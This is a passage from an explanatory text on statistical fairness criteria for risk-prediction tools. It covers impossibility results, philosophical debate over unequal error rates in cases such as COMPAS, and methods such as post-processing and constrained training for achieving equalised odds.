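The results on conflicting criteria concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. However, these approximations can be loose in practice.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that are arithmetically possible when each may differ between groups by up to a set tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. The tolerance is easier to meet with a more accurate tool. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the tool has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in the first group. If those error rates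 are 5% and 25% in the second group, the two groups' predictive values are 89% and 87%, so all three measures are within five points. If both error rates in the first group are instead 30%, its predictive value is 70%. Even if both are 25% in the second group, the lowest the tolerance allows, the predictive value there is only 56%, which is 14 points lower.

Equal overall error is easier to combine with equalised odds. If the false positive and false negative rates equal each other and are the same in both groups, as in the parole tables of Berk and colleagues, each group's overall error rate also has that value, whatever its base rate.

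Bell and colleagues tested their claim on 16 prediction tasks from five real data sets. They used an optimisation program to search for sets of people to select, of different sizes, that met all three constraints. When base rates were within a few points of each other, the program often found one at every size. For a Ukrainian school examination in German, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, it found none at any size. However, the program chose people using their known outcomes, so its successes show only that a suitable selection exists, not that a model could find one from the features available beforehand.

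Elzayn and Goldin give an exact account of what remains when equality fails. Their identity applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. It adds up the gaps in average scores between groups and the miscalibration within groups, with weights for how many people each affects. The total is always

mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

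For the invented scores used earlier to illustrate calibration, with base rates of 50% and 20%, the mean squared error is 0.149. Group A makes up 71% of people with a new arrest and 38% of those without, so the total is about 0.049. Since these scores are calibrated in both groups, the whole total comes from gaps in average scores. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move this total between the different kinds of unfairness, while a more accurate score reduces it. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small. The conflict does not necessarily arise when the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no.

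Smola and Smola derive a similar price for combining equal selection rates with equalised odds. In each group, the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate satisfies

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + error gap) / base-rate gap,

where the error gap is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Tool B in the mortgage example is exactly at this limit. Its error gap is zero, its selection gap is 9.3 points and the base-rate gap is 23.3 points, which allows a difference of at most 40 points between TPR and FPR. A designer who wants to halve the selection gap without introducing an error gap must also halve that difference. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies limits on the ratio between group errors instead of the gap.

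### Base rates that respond to the tool

All these results treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption and model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing a tool will later classify them. Complying has a personal cost, and a favourable classification has a benefit r, called the stakes. A person complies if the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR), the expected gain from complying. The base rate is the share of people who comply, so an institution can change it by changing the stakes.

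Penn and Patty prove that an institution can always achieve both equalised odds and predictive parity in this model. The institution first adds randomness to the classifications until error rates match, then sets the stakes for each group so that base rates match too. The same classification may therefore have to carry different consequences for different groups. In one example, compliance costs are higher throughout the second group, so without any incentive 50% of the first group would comply but only 16% of the second. Bringing both to 50% requires larger stakes for the second group.

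Equal stakes can give both groups the same base rate if neither group has consistently higher costs. In a second example, a strong enough incentive brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the only equal stakes that equalise the base rates penalise compliance, which falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

The model applies to decisions people make expecting to be classified, such as whether to pay tax or report income honestly. Penn and Patty say it does not apply to characteristics people can no longer change, such as a criminal record or a medical diagnosis. Even where it applies, an institution would need to know how strongly each group responds to incentives, and it might have to defend giving one group a larger reward or a harsher penalty for the same classification.

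## Is an unequal error rate a sign of unfair treatment?

A risk tool usually cannot have equal error rates and equal predictive values at once, so its designers have to decide which matters more. The case for equal error rates begins with the harm that mistakes do to people, as when a judge detains someone who would have committed no offence. In Broward County, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been mistakenly flagged as high risk.

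### Arguments for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly because it lets a lender approve different shares of two groups if the groups repay at different rates. But among people who would repay, the chance of a loan must not depend on the group. A lender with perfect predictions would always satisfy equalised odds.

They also argue that the criterion gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions. Suppose a lender predicts repayment well for the majority and badly for a minority. Without a constraint, the minority suffers because the lender wrongly refuses its members more often. Under equalised odds, the lender cannot be more accurate for the majority than for the minority, so it also loses money until it collects better data.

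In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman separates what a decision maker should believe from what they should do. Predictive parity helps with belief, since it means a judge can trust a high score equally whatever the defendant's race. But action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In one of her examples, a doctor treats a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house. Infection is very unlikely, but untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful civil judgment.

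Hellman concludes that fair treatment means weighing false positives against false negatives in the same way for each group. A country that convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, would discriminate. She therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In the corrected Broward data, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 49%). The tool appears to weigh missed offences more heavily than mistaken flags for Black defendants, and the reverse for white defendants.

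Hellman herself says this appearance is misleading, because the error ratio depends on who comes before the court as well as on how the court treats them. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the courts would make a very different mix of errors than they do with well-founded arrests, even under the same standard of proof.

### One threshold and two error rates

Suppose a court has exactly correct risk scores and detains everyone whose risk of a violent offence is above 50%. There are two groups of 100 people each.

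| Risk score | Group A, people | Group A, would offend | Group B, people | Group B, would offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 70 | 14 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 30 |

In group A, the court detains 30 people, 12 of whom would not have offended. The group has 60 people who would not have offended, so its false positive rate is 12/60, or 20%. In group B, the court detains 20 people, including 8 of the 70 who would not have offended, so the rate is 8/70, or 11.4%. Yet everyone detained had the same 60% risk. The rates differ mainly because group B has so many people at 20% risk, who enlarge the denominator but are well below the detention threshold.

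The court could equalise the rates by also detaining the ten people in group B with a risk of 40%. Six of them would not have offended, so group B's false positive rate would rise to 14/70, or 20%. But the court would still be releasing 40 people in group A with the same risk, so equal error rates in this example require a different standard for each group.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A test for discrimination should focus on people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, and check whether the threshold is the same for each group. Error rates also count everyone far from the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that every measure calculated from the classification table has this defect. Their objection therefore also undermines Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, which relied on predictive value.

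They illustrate it with arrests for violent offences in Broward County, where the base rates were 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two thresholds, but it also describes the standard for white defendants as too strict, which fits only the order given here.) Some white defendants would be jailed at a risk between 17% and 25%, which society had judged acceptable. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% would be released, so Black communities would suffer more crime if the victims of violent crime mostly live in the offender's own community. Both groups would be worse off, provided that 25%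 was the right threshold for each.

A group's false positive rate can also improve while its situation gets worse. Suppose prosecutors start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and the courts release them before trial because their risk of violence is low. The number of harmless Black defendants in detention stays the same, but the total number of harmless Black defendants rises, so the false positive rate falls.

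Corbett-Davies and Goel also use the Broward data to dispute the argument about incentives. Their model ranked Black and white defendants about equally well (the areas under the ROC curve were 0.76 and 0.75), so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from poorer information. They could even remove the gap by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates matched once the area under the curve had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. This is a good argument against requiring only equal false positive rates. It is weaker against equalised odds, which also constrains false negative rates, because averaging the scores makes the tool miss more of the Black defendants who do offend.

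### The estimated cost in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated what would be lost by equalizing false positive rates. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained a model, with race excluded from its inputs, to predict an arrest for a violent offence within two years. They then compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored 5 or higher.

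The rule that prevents the most violent crime applies a single threshold. Under it, the court would detain 32% of the Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent offence and 14% of the white defendants who would not. Equalising those rates had two estimated costs:

- Violent crime by released defendants rose by 7%. This is a relative increase over the single-threshold rule, not seven percentage points.
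- Of the people in detention, 14% were low risk, meaning that the single-threshold rule would have released them. In a sample of this size that is about 140 of roughly 1,010 detainees, and the court would release an equal number of riskier people in their place.

Equal detention rates cost more, at 9% and 17%.

These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data, and they show that the conflict occurs in practice. They are less useful as a forecast, because detention before trial can prevent only the offences that would happen before the case ends, while the study counted arrests over two years. The study also treated every detention as equally harmful. If detention does more damage to Black defendants, that alone could justify a higher threshold for them, and part of the 7% would be in exchange for a real benefit.

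*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data and a fixed threshold, a more accurate classifier has less infra-marginality, up to a small margin. The same holds within each group.

### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that unequal error rates need not be unfair even when base rates are equal. He imagines people who are each given a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts how each coin will land. It uses the label as the risk score, predicts heads if the label is above 0.5, and ignores the room. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels.

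| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm does worse in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. He takes it as obvious that the algorithm is fair to the people in both rooms, so he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. Minimax fairness is not on his list, but the algorithm satisfies it because no other rule has a lower expected number of mistakes in either room.

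The example supports this conclusion, but it is a narrow one. Hedden acknowledges that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and influence how people live. The rooms also hold only 20 people each, so chance can give them very different sets of coins. If they held thousands, random assignment would give them nearly the same mix, and their error rates would nearly match. A large and lasting gap between two races therefore has some cause other than chance, and the example cannot show whether that cause is innocent.

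*People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concedes that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system. But it holds that Hedden's argument does not apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them. One reason to agree is that a coin's label gives that particular coin's chance of landing heads, and no better prediction exists. A risk score gives only the rate of new arrests among people with similar records, and a tool with more information might distinguish between those people.

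Hedden's second version uses real people and real features. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and only the assignment of people to rooms is random. But Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone. Its scores can be calibrated for both races and still lead it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

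A defender of equal error rates could also redefine an error as misjudging which way a coin leans, rather than how it lands. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads leans towards heads even if it lands tails. Under this definition, the algorithm makes no errors in either room, so the example no longer counts against equal error rates. Error rates defined this way are much harder to audit, because court records show who had a new arrest but not what each person's chance of one had been.

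### Long's mistaken grade

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates give nobody grounds to complain about how their group was treated. In his example, a course has two sections, and each paper deserves an A or a B. The grader makes mistakes, but in both sections 80% of the papers given a B deserve one.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
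| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the grader gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the grader would have treated his paper the same way there. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives a group's members no reason to wish they belonged to another group, they have no complaint that the procedure is unfair to their group, and that if they have no such complaint, the procedure is not unfair to their group.

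Whether Filbert should prefer section 1 depends on why the rates differ. If the A papers in section 2 are closer to the borderline, Filbert's paper would get a B in either section, and Long is right. If the grader expects weaker work from section 2 and gives its doubtful papers a B, Filbert would have a good reason to prefer section 1, even though a B could still be correct 80% of the time in both sections. Long rules out the second explanation by stipulating that the grading procedure is the same, but an auditor who has only the numbers in the table cannot rule it out.

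Long also argues that equal false positive rates can lead to absurd recommendations. If a county gave money to everyone with a high risk of a new arrest, equalising false positive rates would mean raising the risk threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. A defender of the criterion can answer that it applies only to errors that hurt people, and a mistaken payment does not. That answers the objection about payments but not the one about grades, where equal rates would mean raising marks in section 2 or lowering them in section 1 for reasons unrelated to the work.

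Long suggests that the intuition behind equal error rates comes from cases without uncertainty. If organisers know that 150 people qualify for a trip and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives everyone the same 20% chance of being left behind. A court does not know which defendants are harmless, so it cannot hold such a lottery among them.

He does allow false positive rates to matter indirectly. Detaining many harmless people from one community may do damage that compounds as the number grows, and there are many reasons to think pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants. Either would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that group. In Broward County, this would move decisions in the direction ProPublica's criticism suggests, but the size of the change would depend on the harm rather than on the gap in error rates.

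### Whose costs set the threshold?

Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer a single threshold, while Long would choose thresholds according to the interests at stake. Both approaches require someone to put a value on each kind of mistake. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision maker's interests, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. Under such a definition, a lender that applied one profitable threshold to accurate scores would be unbiased even if its decisions widened existing inequality. Kasy wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both across and within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly agree, since they allow different lending standards for different groups where that would improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

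Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, which depends on the organisations that use the algorithms. This doubt applies to calibration and single thresholds as much as to error rates.

### Looking for the cause of a gap

Hellman, Hedden and Long all accept that an error gap can be evidence of unfairness. Hedden says it may be prima facie evidence, and Long sees it as a reason to scrutinise the decision process. Hellman goes furthest, arguing that the gap creates a duty to investigate, especially when the group with more false positives has suffered past discrimination. In her view, the gap justifies paying for better data that might otherwise not seem worth the cost.

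Hardt and colleagues proved that situations that may differ in fairness can produce identical statistics for groups, predictions and outcomes. An auditor therefore has to look beyond the classification table and examine how the tool and its data were produced.

Some causes of unequal error rates are easy to check. Decision makers may be using different thresholds for different groups, or the same score may correspond to different risks in different groups. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women to avoid this problem. Hellman argues that American law gives designers more room than they assume to use race in a similar way, to decide which facts should count for whom. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants.

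Other causes are harder to detect. The tool may leave out facts that would separate safe from risky members of one group, as the bank's postcode scores do. The recorded outcome may also be wrong, if police are more likely to arrest reoffenders of one race.

A gap may also remain after all these checks because the groups differ in risk. Hellman's other concern, which she calls compounding injustice, then applies. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts reoffending, an accurate score makes that injustice a reason for harsher treatment. She regards this as a reason to hesitate before using the data, not a ban. Hedden would rather address such causes directly, for example through criminal justice reform or changes to the tax code, and leave a fair algorithm as it is. He adds that the people who design risk tools rarely have the power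 to make such changes, and that in some cases they should modify or abandon even a fair algorithm because of its effects.

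## How is a classifier made to have equal error rates?

A designer can equalise error rates after training, by adjusting the classifier's decisions, or during training, by restricting which classifiers training can produce. Both methods require an exact definition of what must be equal.

### Three definitions

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction, where Y and Ŷ are each 1 or 0. Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as the condition that Ŷ is independent of A given Y. For any two groups a and b, this means

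P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation for y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal, and the equation for y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal. Equal opportunity requires only the equation for y = 1. Hardt and colleagues are thinking of decisions where Y = 1 is the outcome that earns a benefit, such as repaying a loan.

Equal overall error requires

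P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = b).

The invented parole table with an overall error of 20% in both groups meets this condition but neither of the others.

### Adjusting a finished classifier

Hardt and colleagues' method, known as post-processing, adjusts a trained classifier's predictions without changing the classifier itself. It keeps or reverses each prediction with a probability that depends only on the person's group and the prediction. With two groups, the designer chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and prediction.

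The error rates that a group can reach in this way form a polygon on a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Its corners correspond to four simple policies:

- Flag nobody, which gives the point (0, 0).
- Follow the classifier, which gives its own point (FPR, TPR).
- Reverse every prediction, which gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR).
- Flag everybody, which gives (1, 1).

Choosing among these policies at random can reach exactly the points in the polygon. Equalised odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in every group's polygon. A small linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, finds the shared point with the lowest expected loss.

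Suppose two groups are the same size and each has a base rate of one half.

| | False positive rate | True positive rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% |

At this base rate, the overall error is lowest where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. Group B's polygon lies entirely inside group A's, so every common point is a point of B's polygon, and the best of them is B's own point, (0.3, 0.7). Group B keeps its predictions. Group A has to move to the same point by getting worse. If the designer reverses a share q of A's predictions at random, its false positive rate becomes

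0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.2 + 0.6q,

which equals 0.3 when q is one sixth. The true positive rate falls to 0.7 at the same q. If group A has 600 people, the classifier was originally wrong about 120 of them. Reversing 100 predictions at random corrects about 20 mistakes and creates about 80 new ones, which brings the total to 180, or 30%. Nobody in group B is better off, so this is levelling down.

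Equal opportunity increases error less in this example. The best solution again leaves group B's predictions unchanged, but for group A it changes one in eight positive predictions to negative at random. A's true positive rate falls to 0.7, its false positive rate falls to 0.175, and its overall error is about 24% instead of 30%.

If the classifier produces a score, each group has a whole ROC curve, and the area between the curve and the diagonal takes the place of the upper half of the polygon. Two groups' curves may meet only at the corners, where the classifier flags everybody or nobody, so one threshold per group is often not enough for equalised odds. The designer can instead give a group two thresholds. A lender, for example, would refuse everyone below the lower threshold, approve everyone above the upper one, and approve people in between with a fixed probability. At each false positive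 rate, every group gets the true positive rate of the group with the lowest curve. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group and no randomness.

Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing a score yields the best possible classifier with equalised odds if the score is the exact probability of the outcome given everything known about the person. A score close to that probability yields a classifier close to the best.

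### The credit-score experiment

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with race divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the next 18 to 24 months. The imagined lender profits from people whose default risk is below 18%, the risk at a score of 620, which is a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. Lending to someone who defaults therefore costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would not have defaulted. The researchers calculated the lender's profit under five rules.

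| Rule | What must be equal across races | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who do not default | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approval rates among people who do not default and among people who do | 80.2% |
| Equal selection | Approval rate among everyone | 69.8% |

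With a single threshold, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes that gap but costs the lender about 7% of the maximum profit. Equalised odds costs almost three times as much, because the scores predict default best for white people and the lender is no longer allowed to benefit from that extra accuracy. Equalised odds also makes lending more cautious, so people of every race who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

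These percentages were calculated from old scores, and no lender tried the rules. The measure of default is also broad, and at the 18% cutoff the chance of default on any particular new loan was only about 2%, so a real lender's costs could be quite different. The ranking of the fairness rules is more informative than the exact figures.

### Constraints during training

Zafar and colleagues, working at the same time as Hardt and colleagues, called unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment" and tried to prevent them during training. The direct way to do this is to minimise the usual loss while keeping the gap between the groups' error rates below a limit. Standard methods may not find the best solution to this problem, because an error rate changes in jumps as people cross the decision boundary and the problem is not convex.

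They therefore constrain a substitute for the difference in error rates. They measure how far each misclassified person lies on the wrong side of the boundary and count everyone else as zero. They then require this distance to have almost no covariance with group membership, which makes its average nearly the same in both groups. The error rates can still differ if one group has many near misses and the other has a few large errors. The constraint is still not convex, but existing heuristics handle its form well, although they aren't guaranteed to find the best classifier.

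Zafar and colleagues compared their method with post-processing on 5,278 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data. Every method in the table uses race at decision time.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Training with both constraints | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Post-processing | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

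Training with constraints kept more accuracy than post-processing but left larger gaps between the groups' error rates. Zafar and colleagues attributed their method's remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people. One advantage of training with constraints is that the finished classifier doesn't need a person's group as an input, which matters where the law restricts group-specific thresholds.

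Constraining only one kind of error can make the other worse. On one synthetic data set, ordinary training left gaps between groups of 25 points in false positive rates and 14 points in false negative rates. Constraining only false negatives cut their gap to 4 points but widened the false positive gap to 55. Constraining both nearly closed the two gaps, but accuracy fell from 80% to 69%. A simpler method raises the penalty for mistakes in the group that has more of them. When this method was used to control both errors on the same data, accuracy fell to 38%, and the false positive gap reversed direction and grew to 43 points.

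*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a more systematic way to reweight the data. It treats fair training as a game between two players. The first player trains a classifier to minimise the total weight of its mistakes. The second player raises the penalties on the fairness constraints that the classifier violates, which changes the weight of each mistake in the next round. After enough rounds, the average of all the classifiers is close to the most accurate classifier that meets the constraints. To use this average, the designer picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision. The method works with any type of model whose training algorithm accepts weighted data.

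An equality constraint can give some people a negative weight. It requires group A's false positive rate to be neither above nor below group B's, so the penalty on each group can be positive or negative. Suppose the two groups have the same number of people without the outcome, and group B has the higher false positive rate. A mistaken flag normally has a weight of 1. The second player raises this weight for members of B and lowers it by the same amount for members of A. If it changes the weights by 1.5, for example, a mistaken flag has a weight of 2.5 in group B and −0.5 in group A, so the first player gains by flagging people in A who do not have the outcome. Ordinary training algorithms cannot use negative weights, so Agarwal and colleagues switch the person's label and use a weight of 0.5. In effect, the classifier trains on a few deliberately wrong labels for the better-served group.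 Algorithms for minimax fairness don't need to do this, because they only have to put more weight on groups with high error.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the game-based method on census income data, COMPAS, law school records and a Dutch census. Almost every method they tried greatly reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where the error rose most. Post-processing left gaps too small to distinguish from zero, as in the experiment by Zafar and colleagues, but its error was sometimes higher than that of the game-based method at a similar level of fairness. The game-based method can handle any criterion that compares averages over fixed sets of people. It cannot handle predictive parity or calibration, because they compare people with the same prediction, and who those people are changes with the classifier.

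### When post-processing discards too much

Post-processing can fail badly if the first step discards information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) prove this with an example in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*. Suppose half of all people have the outcome, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and one other feature matches it for 90%. Given the outcome, the feature and the group are independent. The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other, with an error of 5%. The first group is then at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0), and both polygons shrink to the diagonal line between those points. Post-processing must put both groups at the same point on that line, and every such point gives an error of 50%. A classifier that used only the feature would have satisfied equalised odds with an error of 10%.

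This does not contradict the optimality proof by Hardt and colleagues, which starts from an exact probability instead of a yes-or-no prediction. In the example, people in the first group have a probability of about 0.99 if they have the feature and 0.68 if they do not. In the second group, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.006. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second recover the feature exactly and so give the 10% error. The adjustment fails in the example because every probability is first rounded to yes or no at one half. Woodworth and colleagues show that the same failure can occur even with unrounded scores if the model may use only a limited number of features, because training then selects group membership and drops the feature that would have been fair.

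Woodworth and colleagues show that no finite data set can guarantee exact equality in the wider population. Even within a sample, exact equality may be impossible. If two people in one group and three in another do not have the outcome, the false positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. Designers therefore have to allow some difference between the groups' error rates. Woodworth and colleagues suggest training with approximate constraints on half the data and then post-processing with the other half. Finding the best fair classifier is computationally hard in general, so they also propose a weaker version of equalised odds that is easier to compute.

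Assuming unlimited data, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove in *Attainability and Optimality* that a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same features usually cannot satisfy equalised odds exactly, because this would require a coincidence between the decision rule and how features are distributed in each group. A randomised classifier can satisfy it under mild conditions and still be useful. They also prove that, with unlimited data and the same loss function, training under the constraint is never worse than post-processing a yes-or-no classifier. This result concerns the best possible classifier, which an actual training run may not find. In their experiments with logistic regression, post-processing had the smallest violation of equalised odds but not the lowest error.

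### Similar people, different odds

Randomness makes exact equality possible between groups, but it can be hard to defend to an individual. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applied the two-threshold method to the 2003 credit data, with rescaled scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. The possible odds also differed by race. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance of approval, which no white applicant could get, and no Black applicant could get the 50% chance.

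Small and colleagues replace the flat probability between the thresholds with a curve that rises smoothly with the score. Equalised odds still holds, and within that range a better score now always improves an applicant's chances. On the credit data and on COMPAS, the curves treated similar people more alike without reducing accuracy. But two people with identical scores can still get different decisions, because the decisions are still partly random. Tang and Zhang warn that people may use a randomised tool in ways that make its decisions deterministic again, which would usually violate equalised odds. For example, someone who can reapply as often as they like will eventually be approved.

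### Mistakes in the group labels

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group, at least during training. Organisations often have to guess, for example by inferring race from surnames. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies what happens when the group labels are wrong while the designer chooses the adjustment but correct when the classifier is in use.

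Post-processing provably does not widen the gap between groups in either false positive or true positive rates if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the group labels are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. The second is that the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to at most 100%, both among people with the outcome and among people without it.

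In the earlier example, suppose a quarter of the people in each group are labelled as members of the other. The false positive rate is then 0.225 for people labelled A and 0.275 for those labelled B, so the measured gap is 5 points, although the true gap is 10. Because the measured gap is smaller, the program reverses only one in eleven of group A's predictions instead of one in six. Group A's true false positive rate rises to about 0.255, which narrows the true gap to 4.5 points instead of closing it, and group A loses less accuracy than it would with correct labels.

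If either condition fails, post-processing can make a classifier less fair. Even a moderate dependence between the label mistakes and the predictions can cause this. Such dependence could easily arise if the same information, such as an address, were used both to guess race and to compute the risk score.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) deals with a harder case, in which the tool has only group labels that were randomly altered to protect people's privacy, even when it makes decisions. Ordinary post-processing then equalises error rates between the recorded groups, but not necessarily between the true ones. A modified linear program can guarantee equal error rates between the true groups, because the first classifier does not use the altered labels, so the designer can estimate its true error rates.

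### Intersecting groups

Equal error rates for women and men, and for Black and white people, do not guarantee equal rates for Black women. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men without the predicted outcome, with these invented false positive rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| White | 0% | 40% | 20% |
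| Black and white together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An audit by race alone or by sex alone can miss a gap in error rates between subgroups defined by both. Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

The number of intersections to check grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 full combinations, many of which will contain few people or none. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a subgroup with an unfair false positive rate is computationally equivalent to the known problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no rule fits the data perfectly. This problem is hard in the worst case, but standard learning methods often work in practice.

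Their solution extends the game of Agarwal and colleagues. A learner trains a classifier, and an auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst fairness violation, which the learner must then take into account. If both players can solve their learning problems, the game converges to the best classifier that is fair to all the subgroups considered. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 study found that several standard fairness methods, including post-processing, often satisfied their constraints for broad groups but left substantial gaps at the intersections of those groups.

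### Post-processing in eight domains

Most tests of these methods have used the same few data sets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a widely used implementation of post-processing, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, in eight domains with up to three types of model in each. The table shows the results under the equalised odds constraint for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

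| Domain | Groups | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice (COMPAS) | Race | 100 points | 66 points |
| Income | Race | 77 points | 42 points |
| Law school, first version | Race | 53 points | 1 point |
| Law school, second version | Race | 52 points | 2 points |
| School mathematics | Sex | 31 points | 11 points |
| Agricultural lending | Type of business | 7 points | 18 points |
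| Health care | Race | 6 points | 4 points |
| Consumer lending | Income | 5 points | 5 points |

Across all models, the gap shrank in 15 of 21 cases. It shrank in 12 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 points, but grew in 4 of the 7 where it began below 10 points. Narla reports a similar pattern for equal selection rates and recommends measuring the initial gap before applying any correction. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin, because the seven cases with small gaps come from only three data sets and the two law school rows use the same data with different preparation.

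Some of the largest gaps come from very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single prediction could move that last group's error rate from 0% to 100%. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduces the initial COMPAS gap in the table from 100 points to 30.

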